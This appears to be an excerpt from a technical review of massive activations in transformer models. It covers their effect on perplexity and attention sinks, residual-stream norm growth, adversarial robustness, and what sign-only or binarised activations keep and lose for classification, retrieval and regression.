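In most transformers, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

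The researchers altered the massive activations in the layer where they first appeared and ran the rest of the model normally. Setting them to zero reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts made almost no difference, so they have to be large but don't have to vary with the text.

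Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the actual next token. A model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size.

| Model | Perplexity, unaltered | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
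|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Some models barely depend on their massive activations, and Owen and colleagues found no clear sign of which models depend on them more. The averages work in all seven models, but the researchers took separate averages for the first token and for later ones. A single average per coordinate would fail, as it does for any unit that is rarely large. If a coordinate has a magnitude of 2,557 on one token in 4,096 and 0.5 on the others, its average magnitude is only about 1.1.

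### What the constants do

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise and disappear. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream, the middle layers carry them along, and one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Nalagatla's next-token test took signs from the final hidden state, after most of this cancellation, so it avoided a problem the same test would face in the middle layers.

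Normalisation makes the tokens that carry these values almost identical. For example, RMSNorm changes two four-dimensional states as follows:

| Original state | After RMSNorm | Sign code |
|---|---|---|
| (1000, −500, 1, −2) | (1.79, −0.89, 0.002, −0.004) | (+1, −1, +1, −1) |
| (1000, −500, −3, 0.5) | (1.79, −0.89, −0.005, 0.001) | (+1, −1, −1, +1) |

The next block receives nearly the same vector in both cases, because the coordinates whose signs differ have small magnitudes. Yet half the signs differ, so the two sign codes are at right angles. A classifier trained on signs could tell these tokens apart using differences that barely change the next block's input.

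The constant vector gives attention a default target. Attention heads, the parts of an attention block that select which earlier tokens to use, often give most of their weight to the first token, whatever that token is, which is then called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) prevented the first token's massive activations from forming in LLaMA3 8B by deleting one feedforward block's output at that token, and the attention sinks disappeared.

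This shows that the trained model depends on massive activations, but a model trained differently may not. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with different normalisation.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| After each block, and on the vectors that match tokens in attention | 10.0 | 92 |
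| Replaced by a tanh-based function on each coordinate | 10.0 | 153 |

The alternatives reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 42 without raising perplexity. All of them kept attention sinks, so a model can create a default target for attention without such large values. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that giving the model a separate channel for constants shrank the outlier activation on the first token but did not remove it.

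In some networks, large values vary with the input. Diffusion transformers generate an image by removing noise in steps, and receive the step number as an input. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the size of their massive activations depends mainly on the step and hardly at all on the text prompt, a result checked with 1,000 prompts. These magnitudes therefore carry information about the step, which would be preserved by averaging over prompts but not over steps.

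### Do later layers read them?

*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) argues that massive activations persist because later blocks barely respond to those coordinates but keep adding to them. Its "erasure" score measures how weakly a weight matrix responds to one coordinate, and is 0.5 if the matrix treats all coordinates alike. In four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, the median score for massive coordinates was 0.70 to 0.78 in the matrix that selects what attention copies, taking each coordinate's score from the layer where it was highest.

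A score of 0.75 means that the squared weights on a coordinate are a third of the average, so the weights are typically about 58% of their usual size. An activation 1,000 times larger than its neighbours would still dominate the sum. The scores show that training treats the coordinates differently, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' term "read-blindness" is a strong one for an effect of this size. The effect is weakest in the key matrix, which determines how strongly other tokens attend to a token and had scores of 0.53 to 0.59. This fits the finding that massive activations help create attention sinks.

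### Large magnitudes can protect the signs

For a unit with weights w, the smallest input change that reverses its sign has length |z| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The magnitude of z therefore measures how stable the sign is. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations make whole networks more stable by moving hidden states away from the boundaries where units change sign.

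They counted how many of these boundaries crossed a small region around each input. They measured how often a prediction stayed the same under an adversarial attack, a small change to the input designed to alter the answer. Then they set the four or six largest activations to zero and compared the result with that of zeroing the same number chosen at random.

| Network | Boundaries, intact | Random zeroed | Largest zeroed | Predictions surviving, intact | Random zeroed | Largest zeroed |
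|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 47.6 | 47.2 | 62.0 | 39.8% | 38.8% | 21.9% |
| Small language model (GPT) | 11.7 | 11.6 | 43.1 | 59.4% | 57.3% | 2.0% |
| Pythia 160M (language model) | 2,483 | 2,518 | 3,256 | 6.6% | 6.1% | 1.0% |

Removing the largest activations brings more boundaries close to the input and makes predictions less stable. The random control matches the number of activations removed but not their size, so the comparison doesn't show that massive activations matter for any reason beyond their size. Zeroing the massive activations also reduced the GPT model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so it damaged more than stability. Replacing them with their averages would show whether a constant is enough to keep the signs from flipping.

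Fahradyan and colleagues also prove that a large enough activation keeps an input at least any chosen distance from every boundary in a layer. The proof assumes that, for some η below 1, the rest of the vector is shorter than η times the massive activation, and every unit's weight on the massive coordinate exceeds η times the length of its other weights.

These assumptions don't fit LLaMA2-7B well. Its two largest activations appear together on the first token, and the second is 59% as large as the first, so η must be above 0.59. With 4,096 weights of similar size, the magnitude of one weight is only about 1.6% of the norm of the rest. The proof also implies that if one coordinate outweighs everything else in every unit, it alone determines all the signs. Every input for which that coordinate is large with the same sign then gets the same sign code, so the signs are perfectly stable but don't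 distinguish those inputs. Real networks can only partly work this way, at least on tokens whose content matters.

### Length in the residual stream

The length of the residual stream vector usually grows as layers add to it. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, an older language model, which makes the vector almost five times as long over those 36 layers. Not every model behaved this way, and in some the vector got shorter over some of the layers.

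The researchers suggest that growth lets a model discard old information. A block receives only the normalised vector, so it can't easily compute how much to subtract to cancel an earlier contribution. Larger new contributions make the old ones relatively smaller. At 4.5% growth per layer, a contribution that stays the same size loses half its share of the vector's length in about 16 layers. The researchers call this explanation a guess, though they found that the attention weights grow at a similar rate.

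*LayerRoPE* (2026) instead interprets the growth as a code for depth, which lets each layer adjust to its position in the network. Length could also carry information about the text, since Figliolia and Millidge point out that it can differ between tokens at the same layer. They add that normalisation hides this difference from the next block.

Length still matters when a block normalises its input, because the block adds its output to the original, unnormalised vector. An update of length 1 at right angles to the stream turns a vector of length 2 by about 27°, but a vector of length 20 by only about 3°. Two tokens whose vectors have the same direction but different lengths would get the same update and then point in different directions.

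The scale of a sign-only reconstruction therefore matters if an experimenter inserts it at an earlier layer, because later blocks will change the reconstruction too much if the scale is too small. *SiameseNorm* (2026) offers indirect evidence that scale matters. Raising the stream's initial length from about 2 to 45 worsened perplexity by 0.4, even though the blocks normalised their inputs.

Models can also work without this growth. Figliolia and Millidge report that their fixed-length design outperformed ordinary transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. In their tests, lengths in the ordinary transformers were up to 120 times those in the fixed-length design.

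### Classifying text from extreme values

An informal study posted on a forum in 2025 tested whether activation values reveal anything about a text when their coordinates are ignored. It used artificial sentences on ten subjects with twelve attributes, such as being in Japanese or in capital letters. For each combination of subject and attribute, it estimated how often different activation values occurred in each layer of six language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. It then assigned each new sentence to the combination that made its activation values most likely.

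Many subjects had F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.35, but Japanese was much easier to recognise. Using only the extreme values raised the average F1 score by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes in four models, but failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models.

This is weak evidence for a code in the magnitudes. The method kept the signs of the activations, so it didn't isolate magnitude. It also used different scoring formulas, averaging the extreme values but summing the full set, so the gain may not come from the extremes. Language and capitalization change how a model splits text into tokens, which could alter the distribution of values without any special code. A fairer comparison would apply one scoring formula to signed values, to magnitudes alone and to signs from known coordinates.

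### Training with one-bit activations

Engineers sometimes remove magnitudes to save memory and computation. The network can adapt if they train it with binary activations from the start, using a straight-through estimator, although the image classifier in *RedBit* still lost accuracy.

Binarising an ordinary network's activations after training can reduce accuracy much more than training the network with binary activations. The accuracy of Yıldırım's image networks fell to chance when binarisation discarded each unit's typical magnitude. *RedBit* used different networks, so comparing the results doesn't measure how much training with binary activations helps. The results fit the idea that such training can move a unit's typical magnitude into other parts of the network, such as its constants or the number of units that respond to the same thing.

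A network with binary activations still computes graded values before reducing them to signs. If a unit has 1,000 binary inputs and binary weights, its weighted sum can take 1,001 different values. The last layer can use its sums directly as class scores. These networks show that signs can carry the information between layers, but they don't show that a computation can do without magnitudes.

### Searching with one bit per dimension

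Search systems often represent each document as a vector, called an embedding, and rank documents by the angle between their embeddings and the query's. An embedding with 1,024 coordinates stored as 32-bit numbers takes 4,096 bytes, while the signs alone take 128 bytes.

If the system rotates the vectors randomly before taking their signs, the formula for random boundaries gives an idea of what is lost by keeping only the signs. Suppose the best document is at 60° from the query.

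| Angle of the competing document | Expected signs that differ from the query, out of 1,024 | Chance that signs rank it above the best document |
|---|---|---|
| 63° | 358 | about 21% |
| 75° | 427 | less than 0.01% |

The best document is expected to differ on 341 signs. The calculation treats the two documents' errors as independent. Comparing signs works well for separating clearly different documents but often mixes up close competitors. A system can therefore use signs to make a shortlist and reorder it with the full vectors, so it needs magnitudes only for a few documents.

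Signs are well suited to searching by angle because vector length doesn't affect the ranking. If a system ranks by dot product and gives more important documents longer vectors, keeping only the signs removes all information about that importance. Storing one length per document would restore it.

### Tasks that need a quantity

Regression requires a network to output a number, not just to rank the right answer first. The signs of the activations in a ReLU network without bias terms are not enough to determine that number, because doubling the input doubles every activation and the output but leaves every sign the same. For example, if the network predicts the total weight of a shopping basket from the quantity of each item, a basket with twice as much of everything produces the same signs, so no readout of the signs alone can predict both weights correctly.

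A network can use constant thresholds to turn quantities into signs. To count up to four, it could use units with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. A count of three gives (+1, +1, +1, −1), and the number of positive signs is the count. This takes one unit per level, and any count above four gives the same signs as four, whereas a single magnitude could keep increasing. Signs read from an ordinary network should therefore do worst where the network stores a count as one growing activation. A network trained with binary activations could avoid this problem for counts within a fixed range.

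A network reduced to its signs can give calibrated probabilities and still lose information about which inputs are hard. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so predictions given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Suppose 100 images, half clear and half blurred, share a sign code, and the full network is right on 90% of the clear ones and 50% of the blurred ones. A sign-only version has to give all 100 the same probability. If that probability is 70%, it is calibrated, but it can't tell the clear images from the blurred ones. A test would therefore need to report the loss as well as calibration, since the loss also measures how well the probabilities separate easy cases from hard ones.

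Göring, Nalagatla and Yıldırım's main experiments measured which class or token ranked first, so good results there don't show how well signs would do at estimating a quantity, a count or a probability. One could test all three in the same network by training new readouts for each, once on full activations and once on signs. Including inputs that differ only in scale would show whether the signs encode the quantity itself or only something that usually accompanies it.
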